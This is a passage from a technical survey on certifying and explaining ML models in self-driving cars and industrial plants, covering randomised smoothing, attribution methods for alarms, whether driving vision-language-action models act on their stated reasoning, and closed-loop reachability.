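Randomised smoothing provides statistical certificates for models that are too large for bound propagation. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and combines the answers, for example by taking their median. A small change to the input then has a limited effect on the combined answer, whatever the network's design. The certificate covers only this combined answer, so the car or plant has to act on it instead of the model's ordinary output.

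### How noise limits an attack

If the software adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, the noisy copies form a cloud around the input. An attacker who changes the input moves the cloud by the same distance $r$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap.

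Percentile smoothing turns this overlap into a limit on the output. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the model's outputs fall when it runs on noisy copies of $x$. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use a bound that holds for every input $x'$ within a distance $r$ of $x$:

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x') \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{r}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

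Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Suppose a developer adds noise of 0.2 metres to each recorded position of a car, and an attacker changes the history by 0.1 metres in total. Then $r/\sigma$ is 0.5, and the median forecast under attack stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. If those forecasts are normally distributed with a sideways standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the median can move by at most 25 centimetres.

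For a detector, the same bound gives a certified radius. Suppose the noise is 0.1 on readings scaled from 0 to 1, and 90 per cent of the noisy copies score above the alarm threshold. The median score stays above it as long as

$$r \le \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \Phi^{-1}(0.1)\right) = 0.1 \times 1.28 = 0.128$$

On a level sensor with a range of 5 metres, this allows an error of 64 centimetres in one reading. If the intruder falsifies 30 readings from each of three such sensors, it allows only 7 centimetres per reading. The noise is 50 centimetres on every reading, so the detector has to work well with errors much larger than the 7 centimetres it is certified against.

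In a running plant, the software has only the received readings, which an intruder may already have changed. The certificate still helps, because distance is the same in both directions. If the detector classifies the received readings as normal with a radius of 0.128, it would also classify the true readings as normal, provided they lie within that distance of the received ones.

### What the sampling confidence covers

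The bound requires exact percentiles, but the software can only estimate them from a finite number of copies. For 99.9 per cent confidence that the upper limit is not too low, it has to use a value above the 69th percentile of the sorted outputs.

| Noisy copies | Sorted output used | Typical limit in the car example | Largest radius for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20th | 93 cm | 0.55σ |
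| 100 | 84th | 49 cm | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | about 737th | 32 cm | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | about 7,058th | 27 cm | 3.20σ |

With exact percentiles, the limit would be 25 centimetres. The last column is for the case where every copy falls on the same side of the alarm threshold.

At 99.9 per cent confidence, unlucky samples make the certified radius too large for at most one input in 1,000. A plant that certified a window of readings every second could therefore have up to 86 faulty certificates a day. The confidence level is not the probability that an attack fails, and it does not measure the detector's accuracy, since a detector that never raised an alarm would receive the largest possible radius for every window.

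### Certified forecasts for pedestrians

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues applied smoothing to three predictors of pedestrians' paths. Each predictor read nine positions and forecast the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. The researchers ran 100 noisy copies of the nine positions through a filter that removes some of the noise, then through the predictor. The bound remains valid because the filter counts as part of the model. At the same final error of 1.2 metres, the filter reduced the certified distance around the last forecast position from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

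The median gave much tighter bounds than the mean. A few extreme forecasts can shift the mean a lot, so its bound depends on the full range of possible outputs. If forecasts could fall up to 50 metres to either side and averaged zero, the bound for $r/\sigma = 0.5$ would be 19 metres each way, however closely the noisy forecasts agreed.

| Predictor | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified final error | Collisions, smoothed | Certified collisions |
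|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

The certified error is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point within the bounds. The certified collision rate counts every scene in which another person comes within the bounds, so it is an upper limit on how often forecasts would collide. EqMotion was the most accurate predictor but had the largest certified error.

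These certificates cover a total change of only 0.1 metres, or about 3 centimetres for each of the nine positions. The published code also treats the percentiles of the 100 samples as exact. At the lowest noise level, 0.08 metres, it uses the 89th percentile as the upper limit, but 99.9 per cent confidence would require the 99th of the 100 values. The published bounds are therefore estimates of the certified ones.

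In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) test whether a forecast stays within a chosen distance of the pedestrian's actual path. They run the predictor on noisy histories, calculate a cautious lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the share of forecasts that stay within that distance, and obtain the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. With noise of 0.4 metres and a lower limit of 95 per cent, the radius would be 0.66 metres. The calculation requires the true future path, so a developer can use it on recordings but a car can't use it while driving.

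One version of the test requires only the best of 20 forecasts to be safe. The other counts a noisy history as safe if the software finds with confidence that at least 99 per cent of its forecasts are safe. Both certificates guarantee only that at least half of the noisy histories still count as safe under attack, and neither covers the single path that the algorithm returns.

In one scene, smoothed versions of Trajectron++ and MID each had a certified radius of 0.73 metres when the average forecast error was allowed to reach 2 metres. AgentFormer could not be certified at that error limit, and its radius was 0.25 metres when the limit was raised to 3 metres. A radius of 0.73 metres is the most that 1,000 samples can certify at that noise level, so the matching results don't show that Trajectron++ and MID are equally robust. The paper's definition of robustness also allows each person's history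 to change by the full radius, but its theorem limits the combined change. If five people's histories changed equally, a radius of 0.73 metres would allow each to change by at most 0.33 metres.

Smoothing with the heaviest noise lowered the best-of-20 error from 0.29 to 0.26 metres for Trajectron++ but raised it from 0.21 to 0.59 metres for MemoNet. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains to a clustering step that removes stray forecasts.

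### Averaging forecasts under attack

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, researchers at TU Delft tested smoothing against attacks that a car could physically drive, instead of computing certificates. They averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy histories. One method added noise to the recorded positions. The other added it to the driver's acceleration and steering, then rebuilt the path with a vehicle model to avoid impossible zigzags. The table shows the average displacement error (ADE) of Trajectron++ at German roundabouts.

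| Version | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 6.335 m |
| Position noise of 0.25 m, not retrained | 0.341 m | 1.405 m | 2.708 m |
| Control noise equivalent to 0.25 m, not retrained | 0.533 m | 2.822 m | 4.880 m |
| Control noise equivalent to 1 m, not retrained | 0.793 m | 10.604 m | 10.088 m |
| Control noise equivalent to 0.25 m, retrained | 0.376 m | 0.487 m | 1.104 m |

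Retraining with noise on the controls cut the error under the smaller attack by 90 per cent, but more than tripled the error on normal data. Without retraining, heavy control noise doubled the error under attack. The benefit was smaller on left turns in a driving simulator, where the best smoothed version of Trajectron++ reduced the error under the smaller attack only from 0.663 to 0.637 metres.

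The researchers used a white-box attack but don't state whether they optimised it against the smoothed predictor or the original one. If it was the original, part of the improvement may only show that the attack transfers poorly to the smoothed predictor. A tester can check this by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies at each step of the search, so that the attack targets the combined forecast. Until someone runs that test, 0.487 metres is known only as the error under this one attack.

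Adding noise to the controls could also make certificates more useful on the road. If a driver drifts a metre sideways over three seconds, the 30 recorded positions change by about 2.5 metres in $\ell_2$ norm. Keeping $r/\sigma$ at 0.5 would require position noise of about 5 metres, which is more than the width of a lane. The same drift requires only 0.22 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration, an $\ell_2$ change of 1.2 m/s² over 30 steps, so noise of 2.4 m/s² would be enough. That noise would still scatter the ends of the rebuilt paths by about 2.3 metres, so the certificate would probably remain too loose for the example requirement's limit of 20 centimetres.

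Averaging can also merge two sensible forecasts into a wrong one. If a car may either turn across a junction or wait, the average shows it stopping halfway. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) group similar forecasts, remove outliers and average within each group. They tested this on 200 left turns, letting the self-driving car go if the predicted chance that the other driver would wait exceeded 95 per cent. Both cars went in 2.5 per cent of cases with their method, 7.5 per cent with ordinary averaging and 16.5 per cent with averaging that only removes outliers. A predictor that makes the car wait more often also does well on this measure, so a developer should count needless waits too.

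Their certificate might guarantee, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the smoothed forecast has at least a 90 per cent probability of lying inside one of several regions. The probability describes the forecast, which still varies with the random noise, and the confidence describes the estimate of that probability. The guarantee can weaken as the number of groups grows.

### Readings that arrive early or late

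In a plant, a small timing difference can look like a large change. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 contain the same pulse one step apart, but the ordinary distance between them is 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each step of one series to one or more steps of the other, keeps them in order, and finds the matching $\pi$ with the smallest total difference:

$$\text{DTW}(x, x') = \min_{\pi} \sqrt{\sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} (x_i - x'_j)^2}$$

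The DTW distance between the two pulses is zero. A certificate based on DTW distance would show that slightly delaying or stretching a signal and making small changes to its values can't alter the detector's decision.

Liu and colleagues derive such a certificate from the smoothing radius $r$. They draw an envelope around the original series, using the highest and lowest values within $w$ steps of each reading. The Keogh bound measures how far an altered series lies outside this envelope. This bound never exceeds the DTW distance, provided that DTW only matches steps at most $w$ apart.

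A series can change without leaving the envelope. If $\Delta_i$ is the larger gap between reading $i$ and the edges of the envelope, $R$ the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, and $M$ the largest gap, the published DTW radius for $r > R$ is

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

This formula gives too large a radius. The proof in the appendix assumes that the altered series leaves the envelope at only one step, but an attacker can get further from the original by leaving it slightly at every step. For example, with four steps, gaps of 0.3 and $r = 1$, $R$ is 0.6 and the formula gives a radius of 0.55. Shifting every step by 0.5 produces an ordinary distance of 1, the limit of what smoothing covers. Each step is then only 0.2 outside the envelope, so the Keogh bound is 0.4, which is less than 0.55.

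The lemma behind the formula supports a smaller radius. A series whose Keogh bound is at most $e$ can differ from the original by at most $R + e$ in ordinary distance. The smoothing guarantee covers that series if $R + e \le r$, so the certified DTW radius is $r - R$, or 0.4 in this example.

The four-step example shows only that the proof fails, because the true DTW distance can exceed the Keogh bound, but a longer series shows that the formula fails too. In a series of 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.3, an attacker could change every 0 to 0.5 and every 0.3 to −0.2. The ordinary distance between the original and altered series is 3.54, but the DTW distance is at most 1.57, because DTW can match nearly every altered reading to a neighbouring original reading only 0.2 away. If $r$ is 3.5, the formula certifies a DTW radius of 2.5, which includes the altered series even though smoothing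 doesn't cover it. The corrected radius of 1.38 excludes it.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, with 50-step windows and 1,000 noisy copies. Between 11 and nearly 100 per cent of inputs received a radius above zero. These shares remain valid, because both formulas give zero when $r$ is at most $R$. But the radii are too large, by a factor of up to about seven if all the gaps are equal and $r$ is just above $R$. On the NIPS-TS-WATER dataset, for example, one detector's published average radius was 0.189, and the correct average must be lower.

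A detector can also have a high certified share and still perform poorly. On credit-card data, smoothing one detector gave 99.86 per cent of inputs a certificate, but its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003. The F1 scores include point adjustment, which tends to inflate them.

Under a DTW-based attack on another dataset, the same type of detector had an F1 score of 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with an older form of smoothing and 0.948 with the new form. The attack was larger than the average certified radius, so this result is also empirical. Calculating a DTW radius doesn't change the detector's decisions, so the gain over the older defence must come from how the new defence combines the scores and filters the noise.

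In the example plant, the DTW certificate would suit slow signals. A tank level that rises by 3 centimetres a minute barely changes within four seconds, so $R$ is close to zero and nearly all of the smoothing radius $r$ remains. A valve that switches from 0 to 1 creates gaps of 1 at eight steps, so $R$ is at least 2.8. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 copies, $r$ can't exceed 0.25, so no window in which the valve switches could be certified.

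### The cost against a deadline

A developer can average a few noisy copies without making a statistical claim. Bahari and colleagues ran 100 copies through EqMotion in less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, 20 copies take about 20 milliseconds, within the example requirement's 60-millisecond limit. SHARP would take 660 milliseconds to run 20 copies one after another, even with only 16 road users, so it could meet the limit only if the hardware ran most of the copies in parallel.

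| Use | Model outputs per input | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging in the TU Delft evaluation | 20 | 0.02 s |
| Forecast bounds by Bahari and colleagues | 100 | 0.1 s |
| Detector certificate by Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 s |
| *TrajRS*, best of 20 forecasts | 200,000 | 3 min 20 s |
| *TrajRS*, all forecasts | 1,000,000 | 17 min |

Some predictors produce 20 forecasts in one run, which would shorten the fourth of these times. Going from 20 to 10,000 copies takes 500 times the computation but raises the largest possible detector radius only about sixfold, from 0.55σ to 3.20σ. Increasing the noise raises this maximum in proportion without extra computation, but eventually makes the model less accurate.

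Developers can avoid the deadline by computing certificates on recordings before deployment. However, most of these certificates describe the median over unlimited noisy copies of the input, while a car that runs 20 copies gets an answer that varies around that median. Figueiredo and colleagues account for this variation by including the number of copies used in operation in their bound. The developer can then estimate the probabilities from a large sample, and the car can use a small one while driving. The certificate still covers only inputs near the tested recordings, so a new scene on the road needs its own certificate.

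### Choosing between noise and bound propagation

| | Bound propagation | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The network itself | The combined answer from noisy copies |
| Guarantee | Absolute | At a stated confidence |
| Access needed | All the network's weights | Outputs only |
| Practical for | Small networks and short sequences | Any model that runs fast enough |
| Permitted changes | Separate limits for each value, and for rates of change | A total change across the noisy inputs |
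| Extra cost in use | None for proofs completed beforehand | Many runs for every input |

For a small plant detector, bound propagation is the better first choice because it leaves the detector's normal accuracy unchanged and can restrict the input changes it considers to the sensors of one PLC. If the bounds are too loose, an engineer can try smoothing with noise added only to those sensors.

This would not be enough against the intruder in the example requirement, who can falsify three readings by half their range for 30 steps, a total change of 4.7. With 1,000 copies, certifying that change would require noise of about 1.9 times each sensor's full range. That much noise would obscure the three readings, and the detector would have to rely on the other 79. An engineer could get the same protection more simply by leaving out the three readings and testing whether the detector can still find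 the overfilling tank from the rest.

Smoothing is more practical for a transformer predictor because the bound-propagation studies certified only much smaller networks. The developer should state the certified change both per position and in total, because a total of 0.1 metres sounds more useful than 3 centimetres per position. If a driver can change the path by more than the certified amount, the safety case has to rely on attack tests against the smoothed predictor.

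## Explaining an output to the person who must act on it

Attack tests and certificates help a developer decide whether to put a model into service. Once the model is running, people and monitoring software have to respond to particular outputs, such as an alarm or a planned path, and they need information about what led to each one.

In the example water plant, the operator has 10 minutes to investigate an alarm. The explanation should list the sensors to check first, with the size and direction of each discrepancy, and the operator should know how often such lists omit the faulty sensor. A vehicle's monitor is software that has milliseconds to accept or reject a path. It needs a number to compare with a limit, such as the distance between the path and the manoeuvre the model described. A crash investigator has months and wants to know which change to the inputs would have changed the output.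 Finding out requires rerunning the same model, so the vehicle has to save its inputs, software version, internal state and any random numbers the model used.

### Scoring each reading

An attribution is a score for how much each input, at each time step, contributed to an output. A window of 30 readings from 82 sensors therefore has 2,460 scores. Gradient attribution uses the same kind of derivative as a white-box attack and measures how fast the output $S$ changes with one reading. Occlusion replaces a reading with a baseline, such as its normal value, and measures how far the output falls. For channel $i$ at time $t$, with baseline $b_{i,t}$, the two scores are

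$$g_{i,t} = \frac{\partial S(X)}{\partial x_{i,t}}, \qquad o_{i,t} = S(X) - S(X\ \text{with}\ x_{i,t}\ \text{replaced by}\ b_{i,t})$$

Readings can also matter in combination. To calculate Shapley values, software starts with a window of baseline values, restores the real readings one at a time, and averages each reading's effect over every possible order.

Suppose a detector compares the rise in a tank's level over two minutes with the rise that the flow meters imply, and squares the difference:

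$$S = (L_2 - L_0 - q_1 - q_2)^2$$

$L_0$ and $L_2$ are the levels at the start and end, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the rises implied by the net inflow in each minute, all in centimetres. The tank is filling by 3 centimetres a minute, but an intruder reports a steady level of 200, so $S$ is 36.

| Reading | Reported | Baseline | Gradient | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 200 | 200 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
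| Level after two minutes (false) | 200 | 200 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Net inflow, first minute | 3 | 0 | +12 | 27 | 18 |
| Net inflow, second minute | 3 | 0 | +12 | 27 | 18 |

Replacing one flow reading with zero lowers $S$ from 36 to 9, so that reading's occlusion score is 27. The two occlusion scores add up to 54, more than the output of 36, because each includes the effect of the two readings together. A flow reading adds 9 if the software restores it first and 27 if it restores it second. Its Shapley value is the average, 18, so the two Shapley values add up to 36.

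Occlusion and Shapley values both give the false level a score of zero, because the intruder happened to report the baseline value. If the software replaced the final level with 206, the value implied by the flows, the level's occlusion score would be 36. The gradient has the same size for level and flow. None of these methods can identify the false reading, because the readings show only that level and flow disagree. The screen should therefore show both, so the operator can compare them with a measurement the intruder can't reach, such as a gauge on the tank.

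A transformer also produces attention weights, which some developers present as explanations. A weight shows how much of a stored vector enters an average, but later layers may ignore that vector. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) includes a SWaT attack that held the readings of two chemical analysers constant. Both analysers appeared in the attention graph for each of the detector's four alarms. But the researchers concede that the graphs don't reliably show the physical chain of causes, especially once controllers react to the disturbance.

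### Finding the moment but missing the sensor

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested ten attribution methods on 70 artificial datasets, with 50 channels and 50 time steps per sample. They raised or lowered a known group of readings to mark the class, so they knew which readings the methods should identify. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers to distinguish the classes, and reported results for models with over 95 per cent accuracy.

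Most combinations of network and attribution method found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel in them. In a plant, such an explanation would highlight the right minute but also most of the sensors. With LSTMs, removing the highest-scoring readings did not clearly affect accuracy more than removing random ones. The type of network mattered more than the attribution method.

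Ismail and colleagues improved the scores by separating the two questions. Their method hides one time step at a time and measures how much the attributions change. For each step whose change passes a threshold, it then hides one channel at a time and multiplies the two results. On a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, from 0.33 to 0.40 when the informative readings had a fixed position, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when their position varied. For the plant's window, the method as published needs 30 extra sets of attributions for the time steps and 82 more for each step that passes the threshold.

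The channels in most of these datasets were independent, but in a plant one falsified level reading soon affects pumps, valves and flows. Attributions could be less accurate there because the effects can look as abnormal as the reading that caused them.

### Attributions for industrial alarms

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested attribution methods for anomaly detectors on 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators, 67 from the SWaT and WADI testbeds and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. Their detectors forecast the next reading from the previous 50. An earlier study had reported success on eight of ten SWaT attacks by listing the sensors with the largest forecast errors.

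Fung and colleagues measured the average rank of the manipulated component, divided by the length of the list. With 82 sensors, a rank of 0.1 means about eighth place. They compared raw forecast errors with several attribution methods, including LEMNA, which fits a simpler model to the detector's outputs for slightly altered inputs.

| | Convolutional | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error was the manipulated component | 39% | 30% | 24% |
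| Manipulated component among the ten largest errors | 68% | 72% | 66% |
| Average rank at the alarm, raw errors | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| Average rank at the alarm, LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| Average rank, window starting with the attack, raw errors | 0.164 | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| Average rank, window starting with the attack, LEMNA | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.107 |

LEMNA did worse than raw errors at the moment of the alarm but better when its 50-step window began with the attack. An early alarm leaves mostly normal readings in the window. For the convolutional detector, LEMNA's average rank was 0.388 when the alarm came within 50 steps, and between 0.10 and 0.12 when it came later. A late alarm can also be a problem, because the attack has time to affect other readings. In one SWaT attack, the testers falsified a chemical sensor, and many other readings changed in response before the GRU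 detector raised an alarm over 100 seconds later.

An operator responding to an alarm doesn't know when the attack began, so the last two rows are more relevant to an investigator, who can try several starting times afterwards. LEMNA was about as accurate on attacks that the detectors had missed, with an average rank of 0.106 for the convolutional detector.

The averages also obscure weaker results for some kinds of attack. With a window that began with the attack, LEMNA's average rank on the convolutional detector was 0.085 for manipulated sensors but 0.291 for actuators with discrete states, such as valves that are open or closed. It was 0.070 for single manipulations and 0.252 for attacks on several components at once. The intruder in the example requirement can falsify three readings, so the figure for several components is more relevant.

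Combining raw errors, gradients and LEMNA, with extra weight on the last two for actuators, gave better rankings than any single method. The combined ranking was best when calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The example operator has time to wait that long.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten components scored 4.29 if it omitted the manipulated one in 5 per cent of attacks, 2.86 at 20 per cent and 1.57 at 40 per cent. A list of all 34 components scored 2.43, so participants preferred it to the short list that was wrong in 40 per cent of attacks. In the tests, the ten components with the largest errors did not include the manipulated one in 28 to 34 per cent of attacks. The survey had seven participants and no real task, so it gives only a rough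 idea of what operators would accept.

Later work has not solved the problem. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the top three candidates included no manipulated component in 14 of 36 SWaT attacks. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) accounts for links between sensors, but an engineer still needs to know the control logic to decide which change caused which. Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, use Shapley values to divide a change in the alarm score between altered equations, such as those of a worn pump, and altered outside conditions, such as a storm. Their method requires a causal model of the plant.

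Finding the right sensor also doesn't show whether it is faulty or under attack. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) reports that, in a simulated oilfield, software correctly identified only 42 per cent of attacks at the moment of the alarm, because early evidence resembled a fault. Acting on the most probable label led to about twice the losses of treating every alarm as serious (8.80 against 4.28 on the study's scale). Waiting six hours and letting an analyst review alarms reduced losses to 2.56, but the example tank overflows in 20 minutes, so its operator should make it safe before deciding on the cause.

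Shi and colleagues compare a detector's stages to help an investigator understand why it missed an attack. They test whether the detector's model of normal operation is out of date, whether its residuals separate attacks from normal readings, and whether its score or threshold fails to use that evidence. They don't claim to find a unique cause for each missed alarm.

### Networks small enough to inspect

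A developer can also choose a model that engineers can examine directly. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, trained a car's steering controller with only 19 control neurons. According to Grosu's *Neural circuit policies*, 253 connections link its 32 inputs to the output. An engineer could disable each neuron, then each of the 171 pairs, and record how the steering changes. Hasani told AIhub (2020) that the developers could identify every cell's role in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the kerbside and the horizon.

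The 19 control neurons are only the last part of the system. Example code on GitHub puts image-processing layers and a layer of 32 units in front of them. If one of those units responds to the kerb, inspecting the control neurons won't reveal whether that unit also responds to a shadow or a painted line. Yuan (2020) reports that the complete network is still 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network.

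These controllers use "liquid" neurons, whose memory changes with the input. In a liquid time-constant network, a neuron's state $h$ follows

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + f(h,x)\right)h + f(h,x)\,A$$

where $f$ is a small learned function of the state and the input $x$, and $\tau$ and $A$ are learned constants. The neuron forgets over a time of about $\tau/(1+\tau f)$. If $\tau$ is one second, raising $f$ from 0.25 to 4 shortens this from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds. As with an LSTM's forget gate, falsified inputs can therefore shorten the memory. Closed-form continuous-time networks, a later design, replace the step-by-step solution of this equation with a direct formula, which makes them faster but leaves memory dependent on the input.

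A small controller is easier to examine but not necessarily robust, as the attack on the toy predictor $2x_2 - x_1$ showed. And although 19 neurons were enough to steer, they may not be enough to forecast what 64 road users will do.

KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a detector that learns relations only between physically connected components. The project reports that the detector catches attacks about as well as leading detectors do. An engineer could check the relations it learns against the plant's drawings, but the detector might miss a relation that the drawings leave out.

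### Whether a driving model acts on its stated reason

Vision-language-action models can write plain-language explanations, such as "slow down for the red light", but the planned path may not depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs produce both from the same visual features, so the text can be a plausible account added to a decision the model would have made anyway. *ReasonBreak* found only a weak correlation between changes in the text and changes in the path.

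Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their reasoning while keeping the images fixed. A model might react to any new wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(\tau_{\text{edited}}, \tau_{\text{own}}) - D(\tau_{\text{paraphrase}}, \tau_{\text{own}})$$

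$D$ is the mean distance between two paths, and $\tau_{\text{own}}$ is the path that follows from the model's own text. For comparison, the experiment measured how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked.

| Model and test data | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
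| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Rewriting the decision had no measurable effect on ORION. The same change moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, so that model's text affects its driving. AutoVLA was more sensitive to the presence of text than to its content.

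The researchers then checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, this happened in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would match. AutoVLA's text therefore described direction well but had little influence on it, perhaps because both followed the same driving instruction. Alpamayo 1.5's text described direction poorly but had more influence, which may have been mostly on speed, since the rewritten decisions also included stopping and accelerating. Curved roads may account for some of the mismatches, because a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

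Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object named in the reasoning. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new text.

Other evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 is mixed. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced its reasoning with contradictory instructions and the path didn't change, but they tested only one scene. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions about causes and accuracy of the planned path. But *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a finding from another benchmark, VLADriveBench, that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions. A small average effect is compatible with a large effect in some scenes and none in others.

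A monitor can use the text even if the text doesn't control the path, because a mismatch between the two may indicate a bad plan. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, 43 of them because they relied on something the images didn't support. Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones.

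One automatic monitor uses another model to judge whether the text and the path agree. Giving the judge the path's position relative to the lane raised F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82 across the judge models tested. False alarms were still common, even though people had already removed the unreliable texts. A monitor in a moving car would have to handle those texts too, and finish its check before the car acts on the path.

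In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. A carmaker may want reasoning that improves driving even if it doesn't explain the model's decision, but an investigator needs that explanation.

### Features inside the network

Researchers also look for explanations in a model's internal vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact, such as "pedestrian ahead", from these vectors. If it succeeds, the network contains the information, but the path may not depend on it. A stronger test changes the vector $h$ along the direction $v$ that represents the fact, and reruns the rest of the network:

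$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If a negative $\alpha$ removes "pedestrian ahead" and the car no longer brakes, the feature affected the braking. The tester should also add a random vector of the same length, because any large change could disrupt the network.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work that changed the speed and height of robot movements in this way. Other researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into many features, with only a few active at once, and tested those features by adding and removing them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that some features respond to only one type of input, so removing the visual feature for a pedestrian might leave a separate text feature in place. Most of this evidence comes from robot control, so a carmaker would need to repeat the tests on its driving model.

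### Checks before relying on an explanation

| Check | Test | Reason to reject the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the named cause, then an unnamed input by a similar amount | Both changes affect the output equally |
| Dependence on the model | Randomise the network's weights and recalculate | The explanation hardly changes |
| Stability | Add ordinary sensor noise | The explanation changes but the output doesn't |
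| Manipulation | Search for allowed inputs that keep the output but hide the true cause | The search succeeds |
| Computing time | Measure the slowest case on the actual hardware | The explanation arrives after the decision |

An intervention should use values that could occur. Setting a tank level to zero while water flows in creates an impossible plant state, so the detector's reaction may reveal little about the original alarm. Removing high-scoring inputs is also not a sufficient test by itself. Ismail and colleagues found that the methods whose top-ranked readings reduced accuracy the most when removed were often those with the lowest precision and recall.

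The manipulation check matters because an intruder who can't silence an alarm may still misdirect the operator. Ismail and colleagues cite an earlier attack that changed a network's explanation without changing its prediction. For the example plant, a tester could let the intruder alter three readings, require the alarm to stay on, and search for values that push all three sensors out of the top ten.

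If one run of the detector takes a millisecond, hiding each of the 82 sensors in turn takes 82 milliseconds, and hiding each of the 2,460 readings in turn takes 2.5 seconds. Estimating Shapley values for whole sensors from 100 random orders takes about 8 seconds. These are all fast enough for an operator. In the car, rerunning SHARP once without each of 16 road users would take about half a second, which is too slow. The carmaker could calculate these explanations after a drive and give the monitor a simpler check. In the plant, the screen could show raw errors as soon as the alarm sounds and replace them with the combined ranking 25 to 50 seconds later.

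## Keeping the loop safe when the model is wrong

A certificate for one output limits the model's error at one moment, but a car or plant acts on thousands of outputs in a row, and small errors can add up. Suppose a model controls the pump that fills the example tank, and each command is certified to be within 0.5 litres a second of the right one. If every command is too high by that amount, the tank gains 1,800 litres an hour and overflows after 6 hours and 40 minutes, even though every command is within the certified limit. A controller that corrects for the measured level would normally stop the rise, so safety over time depends on how the model, the plant and the sensors act together.

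### Bounding the loop step by step

Closed-loop reachability computes limits on every state that the vehicle or plant could reach. The software starts with a set of possible states, bounds the model's output for all of them, uses the physics to bound the next state, and repeats. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, study systems in which each new set $\hat X_{t+1}$ has to contain every state of the form

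$$x + \Delta t\,\big(F(x) + B\,u(x) + \epsilon\big), \qquad x \in \hat X_t,\ \epsilon \in E$$

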